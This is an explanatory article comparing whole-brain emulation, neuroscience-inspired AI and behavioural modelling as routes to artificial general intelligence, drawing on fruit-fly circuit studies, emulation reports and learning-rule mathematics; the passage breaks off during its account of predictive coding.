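# Brain emulation, neuroscience-inspired AI and behavioural models as routes to artificial general intelligence

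## Brains, models of brains, and three routes to general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that people handle. Researchers have proposed three ways of using human beings as a guide to building one. Whole-brain emulation would copy a brain into software, neuron by neuron, closely enough that the copy produces the same outputs through the same internal processes. Neuroscience-inspired AI uses a way that brains learn or organise information, without copying any particular brain. Behavioural modelling ignores the brain and trains a system on what people say, write and choose.

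### What "general" means

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that AGI has no agreed definition, and many of the proposed definitions come from companies that sell AI systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, treats the term as covering a family of related concepts. It defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's founding charter. Other definitions it lists require systems to match the best human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks, or to automate nearly all of AI research.

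*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from psychology instead. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. Ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and hearing, are worth ten points each. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in the second half of 2025, scored 57 out of 100, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

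The definition of AGI affects how the routes compare. A faithful emulation of an educated adult would pass the psychological test almost by construction, while a system trained on text could meet the economic definition yet lack some ability that every adult has. People can also disagree about whether a given system is already AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Astra had scored 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar puzzles when it used a kind of software scaffolding unavailable to rival developers, and 62.7% with neutral scaffolding. The benchmark's organisers replied that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

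### A fly tastes sugar

A hungry fruit fly that touches sugar extends its proboscis, the tube-like mouthpart through which it feeds. *Long-range projection neurons in the taste circuit of Drosophila* describes this response as innate and notes that bitter compounds mixed into the sugar suppress it. Even this small behaviour involves nearly everything a brain modeller has to account for.

It begins with neurons, the cells that carry signals through a nervous system. Some neurons on the fly's legs and on the tip of its proboscis respond to sugar. When the input to a neuron passes a threshold, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its fibre to its synapses, the contacts through which it influences other neurons. At most synapses the spike releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that raises (excitation) or lowers (inhibition) the voltage of the receiving neuron. The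 receiving neuron adds up these effects from all the cells that connect to it and spikes if the total reaches its own threshold.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2022), in *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, traced the path of these signals from the sugar-sensing neurons through three intermediate layers to the motor neurons that move the proboscis. One of these motor neurons, MN9, lifts the proboscis's largest segment. A separate path from the bitter-sensing neurons joins just before the motor neurons and inhibits the circuit there, so the fly weighs sweet against bitter at a late stage. To find out what individual cell types do, the team genetically altered flies so that light would switch a chosen type on or off (optogenetics), then watched the proboscis.

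A connectome is a full map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. The connectome of an adult fly's central brain has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, according to Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to the Allen Institute, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, in *How far are we from human brain simulation and what will it mean for science?* (2026).

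The wiring alone does not determine what the fly will do, because fed and starved flies respond differently to the same sugar. Part of the reason is dopamine, which acts in this circuit as a neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how whole groups of neurons respond. *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila* reports that starvation makes the sugar-sensing neurons respond more strongly, that this effect requires a dopamine receptor in those neurons, and that a single dopamine-releasing neuron is the likely source. Silencing that neuron makes starved flies extend the proboscis less often, and making it more excitable makes even fed flies extend it more often. Shiu and colleagues found in 2022 that hunger also affects two cell types in the first layer after the sensory neurons.

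Experience also changes the response. In *Optogenetic induction of appetitive and aversive taste memories in Drosophila*, Jelen, Musso and colleagues (2023) paired tastes with artificial activation of the dopamine neurons that signal reward or punishment. The flies formed memories that changed how they later reacted to those tastes. Such learning depends on plasticity, the change in synapses or neurons through activity. For taste memories, this happens in circuits of the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain involved in learning.

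### Artificial neural networks

The networks behind present AI systems borrow their name from this biology and rather little else. An artificial neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b an adjustable constant, φ the fixed function and y the output. A weight roughly corresponds to a synapse's strength. But y is just a number, and in the usual design the unit sends no spikes, has no voltage that builds up and leaks away, and has no equivalent of dopamine.

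The weights start out random, so an untrained network produces noise. Training makes it useful. The network makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the right answer and expresses the error as a single number, L. Backpropagation then works backwards from the output through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how much L would change if that weight changed slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

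w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. In a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, the first and longest stage of training uses a very simple task: predict the next piece of a text from what came before it. Developers repeat the cycle over enormous quantities of writing.

Developers usually freeze a model's weights once training ends. A language model can use what a person told it earlier in a conversation, because the earlier text remains part of its input, but the conversation doesn't change the weights. Developers do release retrained versions, and some systems save notes to a file and read them back later. A fly doesn't have separate periods for learning and use. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage, which is consistent with this difference, but their 2025 result covers only one model, which lacked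 a better substitute for changing its weights.

### Levels at which a person could be modelled

A computer model of a person could follow every protein in every cell, or it could contain only a record of what the person tends to say. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an Oxford University technical report that set the terms for much of the later discussion, lists eleven levels of detail, numbered from coarsest to finest. The list is adapted from a scheme that John Fiala introduced at a workshop in 2007. The table combines the eleven levels into five and adds behaviour, which is not on the list because every level there represents something inside the head.

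| Level | Number in Sandberg and Bostrom | What the model represents | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 6–11 | Concentrations of chemicals and proteins, down to single molecules and quantum interactions | The molecular contents of every cell |
| Compartments of a neuron | 5 | Voltages, ion channels and currents in each stretch of a branching cell | The cell's shape, the type and place of its channels, and the wiring |
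| Point neurons | 4 | Each neuron as a single voltage with a threshold | A connectome, the sign and strength of each synapse, and recordings of activity |
| Brain regions | 2–3 | Average activity of groups of neurons, and the links between regions | Recordings from groups or regions, and a coarse map of connections |
| Cognitive processes | 1 | Memory, attention or planning as operations on information | Experiments that separate one mental process from another |
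| Behaviour | none | Only the relation between a situation and what the person says or does | Text, speech, recorded actions and choices |

The two levels that come up most often in brain modelling are compartments and point neurons. A point neuron has no shape. In its commonest form, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage V obeys

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + input

so that V drifts back towards its resting value V₀ at a speed set by τ unless input pushes it away. When V reaches the threshold the neuron spikes and V resets. The 2024 fly model of Shiu and colleagues consists of such neurons, and a spike in one shifts the voltage of the next in proportion to the connection between them in the connectome. A compartment model instead divides each neuron into many short segments with voltages of their own, because a real neuron branches widely and a signal arriving far out on a branch need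 not have the same effect as one arriving near the cell body.

Sandberg and Bostrom point out that modelling a brain at a fine level of detail requires huge amounts of simple information, such as the types and positions of molecules, and a great deal of computing power. Coarser levels need less of both, but the modeller has to understand much more, because nobody can write down the rules of planning as confidently as the rules of mechanics.

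Whole-brain emulation works in the lower half. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants placed the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6, from spiking point neurons to the concentrations of chemicals inside compartments. Emulation needs both recordings of neural activity and a map of the brain's wiring, which are hard to get from the same animal. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living brain, then fix the brain chemically after death, slice it, image the slices and trace the wiring. The wiring provides the model's structure, and the recordings are used to set the quantities that the wiring doesn't determine and to check the result.

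Neuroscience-inspired AI isn't tied to one level of detail. An engineer might take an idea from the study of single synapses, whole regions or human memory, and express it in whatever form suits a computer. Someone who read about the fly's dopamine neuron could build a network in which one signal adjusts the sensitivity of many units at once, without a map of the fly's brain. This route needs a neuroscience finding clear enough to restate as a rule. The machine still has to learn, so it also needs training data or an environment to practise in, like any other AI system.

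Behavioural modelling sits on the top rung and needs no brain data at all, only records of what people have said and done.

### Simulation and emulation

A model can match a system's outputs without reproducing the process that generates them. Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also mimics its internal causal dynamics, at some suitable level of description. They borrowed "emulation" from computing, where a modern machine can run an old machine's software by reproducing what the old processor did to its stored bits, without reproducing the currents in its circuits.

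They also give a stricter version. Describe the original system by a state x that changes over time under the influence of inputs I, and by outputs O that depend on the state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The model has a state X of its own, with rules F and G in place of f and g. It simulates the original if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if, in addition, F is the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The match then comes from the way the states evolve, and not from a clever choice of G. (Taken literally this asks too much of a brain, where noise and chaos would make even two perfect copies drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a copy that behaves within the range one would expect of the original under the same noise.)

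A programmer could write a few lines that return "extend" for sugar, "extend more readily" for sugar after starvation and "withhold" when something bitter is present. The program would be a decent simulation of the fly in those cases, but nothing in it corresponds to MN9, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if MN9 fell silent. An emulation must also predict that correctly. Shiu and colleagues tested their 2024 model partly by silencing neurons in it one at a time.

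Any claim to have emulated a brain depends on the chosen level of detail. A model can reproduce the causal steps between neurons and still leave out the chemistry inside them. Such a model is good enough only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning a level at which the larger processes no longer depend on the details of the smaller ones, so that a simple summary can replace those details. They assume that the brain has such a level, and accept that emulation would be infeasible if it did not.

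Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the 2008 distinction and add a minimum list of biological properties that a model must have to count as an emulation. They give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They say this is because a diary holds far less information than anyone would need to work out the state of its writer's brain. This thought experiment concerns copying a particular person, which general intelligence does not require.

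Some writers don't keep to the distinction between simulation and emulation. The Allen Institute article uses "human brain simulation" in its headline to mean emulation. In the same article, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, calls language models brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), he calls them successful brain simulation models. That is correct under the 2008 definition, but it doesn't mean that such a model contains a brain.

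### Two kinds of behavioural model

Large language models are the most familiar behavioural models, and they are built to be useful. They first learn from text written by a very large number of people, so they model something closer to human writing in general than to any one mind. Developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers and on problems with checkable solutions. Afterwards, a system may well do things that no person in the original data could do, which its developers would consider a success.

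Psychologists build another kind of model to predict what people will choose. In the experiments that supply the data, a participant might choose between a certain £5 and a one-in-three chance of £20, then do the same for a few hundred other pairs of options. The model takes a description of each pair and returns a probability for each option. Its builders score it on choices, or on whole participants, that they held back from training.

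The two differ most clearly in how they should treat human mistakes. If most people turn down the gamble even though it pays more on average, a choice model that always accepts it has failed, but an assistant that shared people's bias when giving advice would be worse for it. Skill at the tasks people do is therefore weak evidence that a system can predict people, and success at predicting people is weak evidence of that skill. The two kinds can still share machinery. Researchers can train a language model further on records of experimental choices, producing a predictor that starts with whatever the model had already learned about people from text.

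## The case for emulating a whole brain

The argument for whole-brain emulation starts with the human brain, which already produces general intelligence. If it does so through physical processes, software that reproduces those processes closely enough should be intelligent too. Engineers wouldn't need a theory of thought to build it, and they could compare the copy with a working original.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that copying a brain requires less understanding of it than one might expect. Researchers can find out how the neurons in a piece of cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) connect and respond to signals without learning why evolution arranged them that way. An emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes over time. They give an example in which groups of neurons have to oscillate in step for a person to combine separate features into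 one concept. A modeller who had never heard of these rhythms would still reproduce them if the neurons and connections were right.

Sandberg and Bostrom admit that emulation still requires some understanding of the brain. Researchers must choose which properties of the tissue to measure and know enough about normal brain activity to notice when the model goes wrong.

Building a general AI this way also requires less than copying a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a scale of success for emulations. A "functional" emulation shows only basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species-generic" emulation has the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever people can learn, so it would be an AGI on most definitions. Only an "individual" emulation has to keep most of one person's memories and skills.

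### What has to be true

The argument works only if the brain's relevant processes are computable. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can compute any function that a physical system can compute. The thesis doesn't cover how long the computation would take or how much memory it would need. Some processes in the brain could be uncomputable, as long as they make no relevant difference to behaviour. The premise also doesn't require a view on consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom think that even an emulation able to do a human job would not depend on strong metaphysical assumptions.

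If the premise were false, software would fail, but a machine built from more brain-like materials might not. *Duplicating the Brain* describes work on such hardware, including an organic device that Keene and colleagues connected directly to dopamine cells in 2020. The junction between the device and the cells changed strength in response to dopamine, somewhat as a synapse does.

The argument also needs scale separation, so that a model can stop at some level of detail above the single molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom note that one can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following its atoms, but that turbulence in a fluid allows no such shortcut. For the brain, they cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's decision about what it sensed. This result is a reason not to average over large groups of neurons, but it leaves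 open whether a modeller can ignore the chemistry inside each one. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists ion concentrations, receptor densities and patterns of phosphorylation (small chemical tags on proteins) as parts of the brain's state.

Finally, researchers must be able to measure whatever the model needs at that level. This premise is the most open to doubt, because it can fail even if the other two hold. An electron microscope shows where neurons meet, but very little about which neurotransmitter a neuron releases, which receptors receive it, or which ion channels sit in the membrane. These properties affect how strongly one neuron influences another. In a small animal, recordings of living neurons could supply some of the missing information. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to rule out recording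 every neuron in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer what most of its neurons do from their structure and molecules, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as an unsolved challenge.

How much this matters depends on where the scale separation lies. If an emulation has to include the states of individual proteins, researchers need a kind of scan that nobody can yet perform on a whole brain.

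### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal, using electrodes or fluorescent molecules whose glow changes as a neuron becomes active. A recording may show that two neurons tend to be active together, but not whether one activates the other, so researchers also switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the rest respond.

The next stage destroys the brain, because researchers preserve it and slice it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick. Laboratories routinely cut and image small samples. A whole brain is harder because a single neuron's fibre may cross thousands of sections, so a lost or torn section can break many connections at once.

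Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next. It sometimes splits one neuron into two or merges two into one, and people have to find and correct these errors, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, which does not yet simulate anything.

To make the map run, modellers have to turn it into equations and fill in the numbers, such as each neuron's threshold and each synapse's strength. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* separates this problem from scanning. It compares a scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, and argues that even a perfect scan is useless without a working model of the parts to run it on. A file of weights is likewise just a list of numbers to someone who doesn't know what each unit does with its inputs.

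Modellers can use recordings to adjust the parameters until the model reproduces the firing rates, spike timing and responses to stimulation. Without recordings, they have to guess the parameters from structure, and many different guesses will be consistent with the same wiring. However, Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings often fail to pick out one set of parameters, so two models could match the data equally well but predict different outcomes when a neuron falls silent. This is a further reason to collect data from experiments in which researchers intervene.

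During the simulation, a computer updates the state of every neuron in small time steps and passes spikes along the connections. If the model includes plasticity, the computer also updates the synapses, and the network gradually diverges from the one the researchers scanned.

An emulated brain also needs sensory input and a body to move. Modellers can provide this embodiment by linking the brain's motor neurons to simulated muscles or a robot, and feeding the resulting sights and touches back in. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that emulating the brain and some parts of the body will be enough. They suggest testing the simulated body by connecting a real animal's nervous system to it and seeing whether the animal notices a difference.

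The last step is validation, in which modellers compare the emulation's activity with recordings they held back earlier, and its behaviour with the original animal's. A mismatch may mean that the map has errors, that the parameters are wrong or that the model leaves out something important, so the researchers collect more data. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a stronger test for an emulated insect or snail, in which researchers train the animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation has kept what the animal learned. With a fly, they could pair a taste with punishment and see whether the emulation avoids that taste. Success would be hard to attribute to general knowledge about flies, because an untrained fly doesn't have the memory.

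Few projects have come near that standard. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports brain emulation, complains of a shortage of published, validated attempts to reconstruct everything a piece of tissue did from data about its structure. In its Brain Emulation Challenge, the organisers generate artificial brains and matching scan data, and researchers try to reconstruct the brains from the data. Because the organisers know every connection, they can show exactly where a method fails. But a method can score perfectly on an artificial brain and still miss something in real tissue that nobody thought to include.

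### The minimum for an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that accompanies the technical report, lists what a model must have to qualify as a "minimal brain emulation". The table shows these requirements beside the ends of the scales in the full report.

| Dimension | Least brain-like | Minimum | Most detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Approximately all in the brain | Approximately all in the body |
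| Wiring | Random or artificial | An accurate connectome at the level of synapses | A complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Cell types | One type of neuron | A diversity of types | Many types, possibly including cells that are not neurons |
| Model of each neuron | Units that never spike | Point neurons | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Timing | No concept of time | The timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |
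| Plasticity | Fixed connections | None stated | Connections that grow and disappear |
| Neuromodulation | None | None stated | Several systems that interact, with feedback |

The two versions define "whole brain" differently. In the full report, Zanichelli and colleagues require at least 90% of the neurons in the biological brain, while the website's definition is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Schons puts the 2024 fly model at just over 127,000 neurons, and the website lists about 140,000 for an adult fly. On these rounded figures, the model has about 91% of the neurons, which meets the full report's definition but not the website's. The 90% threshold is more useful for judging existing models because it comes with the detailed scales, but neither threshold is a known point at which a brain starts or stops working.

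A model that meets the minimum may still be a poor copy. Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately, by how well the model's predictions match the animal. They also rate outputs on separate scales, including how complex the behaviour is, whether it holds up out-of-distribution (in situations unlike those in the data used to fit the model), and whether the model can learn over seconds, days or years. For general AI, those scales matter more than the minimum. A network whose synapses never change could satisfy the website's list but would have the same trouble forming lasting memories as a language model with frozen weights.

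Schons requires more of what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, which must have compartment neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, some non-neuronal cells and a virtual body. The two lists differ because of uncertainty about scale separation. Nobody has shown which of the extra features a brain could do without.

### Why anyone would want one

Most people who work on emulation want to understand the brain. In a computer model, an experimenter can silence any neuron, restore it and run the same moment again, which is impossible in a living animal. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) claims that no other tool combines so much biological realism with so much experimental control. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons adds that engineers could search emulated brains for solutions to computing problems, much as chemists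 search plants and animals for useful molecules. Emulations would then serve neuroscience-inspired AI, even if nobody used them as AI systems.

A more immediate use is in medicine, where researchers could try versions of a treatment on the model and drop the unpromising ones before testing any on animals or patients. Schons doesn't expect this to replace drug trials, just as simulated aircraft haven't replaced wind tunnels, but he thinks it could help researchers choose which neurons or brain areas to target.

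Some supporters hope that an AI with the human brain's architecture would also share human values. Schons began his work on emulation largely for this reason, but he writes in the Asimov Press essay that he has become less certain of it, given how fast other AI is developing. A shared architecture would be a limited guarantee, since people already share this architecture yet disagree about values and sometimes do terrible things.

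The economic motive for emulation is that software is easy to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the possible effects large enough to justify research even if emulation was unlikely, and cited early papers by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson later developed the idea in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. He assumes that emulations arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, and that nobody understands them well enough to redesign them much. An employer who needs a thousand engineers can then copy one excellent engineer a thousand times. Competition between copies pushes wages down towards the cost of the computers that run them, and the economy grows far faster than today's because new workers no longer take years to grow up. Given the assumptions, much of this follows from ordinary economics. The weak point is the assumption that emulations arrive first,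 because employers would have little reason to pay for ems if cheaper AI could already do the same work.

### Aeroplanes and birds

A common objection is that aeroplanes fly without copying birds. They have jet engines and metal frames instead of feathers and flapping muscles. Schons himself uses the comparison in the Asimov Press essay to explain how language models differ from brains. If a machine can reach the same result by simpler means, copying 86 billion neurons looks like wasted effort.

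A supporter of emulation can answer that aircraft designers didn't need to copy birds, because they could measure the lift on model wings of different shapes and find rules that apply to both birds and aeroplanes. Nobody has comparable rules for intelligence, and there may be none if the brain's abilities come from many evolved parts that no short theory describes. A copy would work even then, because it would include those parts. Emulation is therefore a fallback for people who doubt that anyone will discover the principles of intelligence. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom could add that emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from theirs.

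This answer was stronger in 2008 than it is now. Developers have since trained large language models on enormous amounts of text and obtained many general skills that nobody had designed, without first discovering the principles of intelligence. Copying the brain is therefore no longer the only option in the absence of a theory. Emulation would remain a useful fallback only if it supplied some ability that such training can't produce, or can produce only at greater cost.

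Emulating a whole brain as a fallback still requires some theory. Someone who built a mechanical bird without knowing any aerodynamics couldn't tell whether the colour of the feathers mattered, so they would have to copy that too. Similarly, a modeller who doesn't know whether the brain's non-neuronal cells matter would have to emulate them, which would take much more work than copying the colour of feathers.

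## The case for building AI on the principles of human learning

Supporters of neuroscience-inspired AI want to copy how the brain learns without copying the rest of it. Like supporters of emulation, they start from the fact that the human brain is the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, but add that the brain need not be the upper limit.

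Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), four researchers at the AI company DeepMind, argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that studying the brain should help engineers decide where to look for general intelligence. There is a vast number of possible AI designs, and probably very few would produce general intelligence, but the brain's design does. Studying it can suggest new algorithms and show which existing ones deserve more effort. If an algorithm performs disappointingly in a machine but turns out to be central to the brain, engineers have a reason to keep working on it.

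Hassabis and colleagues treat biological plausibility as a guide rather than a requirement. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between a system's goal, the steps by which it reaches that goal, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. They look to the brain for the first two.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, goes further in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*. He claims that understanding the brain well enough to build an AGI like it is far easier than understanding the brain. He loosely compares the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which an engineer can do without knowing what each weight in the finished network does. If most of the brain is also a learning algorithm that starts out nearly empty, much of an adult's connectome records what that person happened to learn, and an engineer could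 build an AGI without copying it.

The search argument is incomplete because engineers, like the builder of the mechanical bird, can't tell in advance which features of the brain matter. Some probably reflect the limits of living cells, which have little energy and no access to the state of distant cells. A method that evolved to cope with those limits might be worse than one a computer could use without them. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that each borrowed principle helps.

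### Animals first, or people

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, a position paper with 27 signatories, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) propose a research programme that starts with matching the abilities of animals. Sensing and movement have been evolving for more than 500 million years, and abstract thought for only a tiny fraction of that time. They therefore expect that matching an animal will be most of the work of building general AI, and that the step from there to a human will be considerably smaller.

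"Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI" proposes an "embodied Turing test", which a robotic or simulated animal passes if observers can't distinguish its behaviour from that of the living species. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Researchers could begin with worms and flies and move on to fish, rodents and primates. Neuroscientists already have detailed records of these animals' behaviour and neural activity.

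AI has so far developed in a different order. Language models learned to converse and solve abstract problems before anyone had built a convincing artificial mouse, which counts against the idea that abstract thought depends on bodily skill. The programme's case is stronger for machines that have to act in the physical world. Zador and colleagues were describing the models of 2022 when they complained that language models struggle with physical common sense, but three years later researchers on the Thousand Brains Project, a research group discussed below, still judged human-like skill at sensing and moving to be out of reach.

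Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) take their principles from psychology instead. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, they argue that a machine with human-like learning would need to build causal models of the world, as well as recognise patterns. A system that recognises patterns can learn that open umbrellas and wet pavements go together. A causal model also implies that closing the umbrellas won't dry the pavement.

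They also want learning to rest on intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. An infant expects an unsupported cup to fall, and soon treats a person reaching for the cup as someone who wants it. Two other ingredients help people reuse what they know. Compositionality means building new ideas out of familiar parts, as when someone who knows about bicycles and boats understands "pedal boat" at once. Learning-to-learn means using experience with one task to learn similar tasks faster.

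Lake and colleagues thought engineers could combine these ingredients with neural networks. But listing the ingredients does not explain how a brain acquires them, or whether engineers have to build them in or could get them through enough training.

### Learning and steering

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and once worked in DeepMind's neuroscience team, thinks AI researchers have neglected the signals that drive learning. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that the field has largely mastered the first two. AI's training signals are usually simple, such as a language model's error in predicting text. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many specific signals that train different regions.

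He bases much of this on Byrnes, who divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, produces little of use at birth and builds a model of the world over a lifetime. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It controls reflexes and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. It also processes some sensory input itself. The superior colliculus, for example, responds to faces and sudden movement without relying on the visual cortex.

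This account has to explain how fixed circuits could reward or punish things that did not exist when the circuits evolved. For example, people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, yet nothing in the hypothalamus represents scientists. Byrnes proposes a set of circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that each learn to predict one thing the steering subsystem is about to do.

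In Dwarkesh Patel's December 2025 interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone gives the example of something small and dark moving quickly towards a child's body. Innate circuits trigger a flinch and a negative reward. A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives input from many parts of the child's world model and learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active just before it.

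A simple rule that would do this is the following. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the activity of the neurons that feed into the predictor, v₁, v₂ and so on the strengths of their connections, and s a signal that equals 1 if a flinch follows and 0 if it doesn't. The predictor's output p and the change in each connection are

p = v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + …

vₖ ← vₖ + η · (s − p) · cₖ

where η again sets the size of the step. Suppose that only the neuron for "spider" is active, its connection starts at 0, and η is 0.5. After one flinch the connection is 0.5, and after two it is 0.75. A neuron that is just as active when no flinch follows ends up with little influence, because later misses cancel its early gains.

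Now someone tells the child, "There's a spider on your back." The words activate the same "spider" neuron, the predictor's output rises, and the steering subsystem can respond with fear although the eyes have detected nothing. The innate circuits never needed to represent the word. They only had to supply examples of real flinches, and the learning subsystem did the generalising. (The steering subsystem must also be able to overrule the prediction. Otherwise a false alarm could cause a flinch, which would then count as proof that the alarm was right.)

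Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of such predictors, including some for social life. He suggests that the innate trigger for laughter is a mild sign of danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as tickling. A predictor trained on tickling and peekaboo could later respond to a joke.

Some findings in animals fit this account. In the Asterisk essay, Marblestone cites a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types. One would expect this if evolution had put many specialised circuits there and a more uniform learning system in the cortex. Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches an older tutor's song, but these error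 signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate.

These findings are good evidence that brains use several teaching signals, and that an animal can compute a reward from something it has learned. They don't show that the human brain contains Thought Assessors, or that such circuits produce shame or friendship. Marblestone calls the theory very speculative and told Patel that it is hard to name the exact next experiment. He would like to map an entire mouse brain first.

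The theory also leaves out the part that matters most to an engineer, which is how to write the reward function. Byrnes expects AGI to be a reinforcement learner, a system that learns which actions bring reward, with a model of the world that it keeps updating. A programmer would still have to write this function, and knowing that people have innate social rewards isn't enough to do that. In Shapira's interview *AI genius returns to warn of ruthless*, Byrnes describes the choice of reward functions as a question for his research programme.

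### Credit assignment with and without backpropagation

Whatever the training signal, a learning system has to determine which synapses to change and by how much. This is called the credit assignment problem. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, but neuroscientists have long doubted that a brain could do the same.

The difficulty is visible in the equations. Let aᵢ be the total input to unit i, φ(aᵢ) its output, and wᵢⱼ the weight from unit j to unit i in the next layer. For an output unit, take the error δ to be the right answer minus aᵢ. Backpropagation computes the error of each earlier unit from the errors of the units it feeds, then changes the weights:

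δⱼ = φ′(aⱼ) · Σᵢ wᵢⱼ δᵢ

Δwᵢⱼ = η · δᵢ · φ(aⱼ)

Here φ′ is the slope of φ. To find δⱼ, the algorithm uses the weights wᵢⱼ, the strengths of the connections that carry unit j's signal forwards. A computer can look these up, but in a brain a spike normally crosses a chemical synapse in one direction, so errors would have to return through other synapses whose strengths somehow matched the forward ones. Neurons would also have to carry both positive and negative errors and keep them separate from ordinary activity.

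Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), the Thousand Brains Project researchers mentioned earlier, argue in *Thousand-Brains Systems* that attempts to make backpropagation biologically plausible conflict with several facts of neurobiology. They regard Hebbian learning as the established mechanism. In its simplest form, a connection grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together:

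Δwᵢⱼ = η · φ(aᵢ) · φ(aⱼ)

Hebbian learning is local because it depends only on the activity of the two neurons that a synapse connects, which can be detected at the synapse. But it has no error signal, so it strengthens a harmful connection as readily as a useful one. Multiplying the change by a dopamine signal for reward would help, but if every synapse receives the same signal, a success also changes synapses that were active without contributing to it.

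Predictive coding is a way to give each synapse more specific information. Every unit has a value aᵢ and receives a prediction of that value from the layer before it. The difference is a local error:

εᵢ = aᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ φ(aⱼ)

During training, the network holds the input and the right answer fixed, while the values in between shift so as to reduce the sum of the squared errors:

daⱼ/dt = −εⱼ + φ′(aⱼ) · Σᵢ wᵢⱼ εᵢ

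Once they settle, each weight changes according to the error on one side of it and the activity on the other:

Δwᵢⱼ = η · εᵢ · φ(aⱼ)

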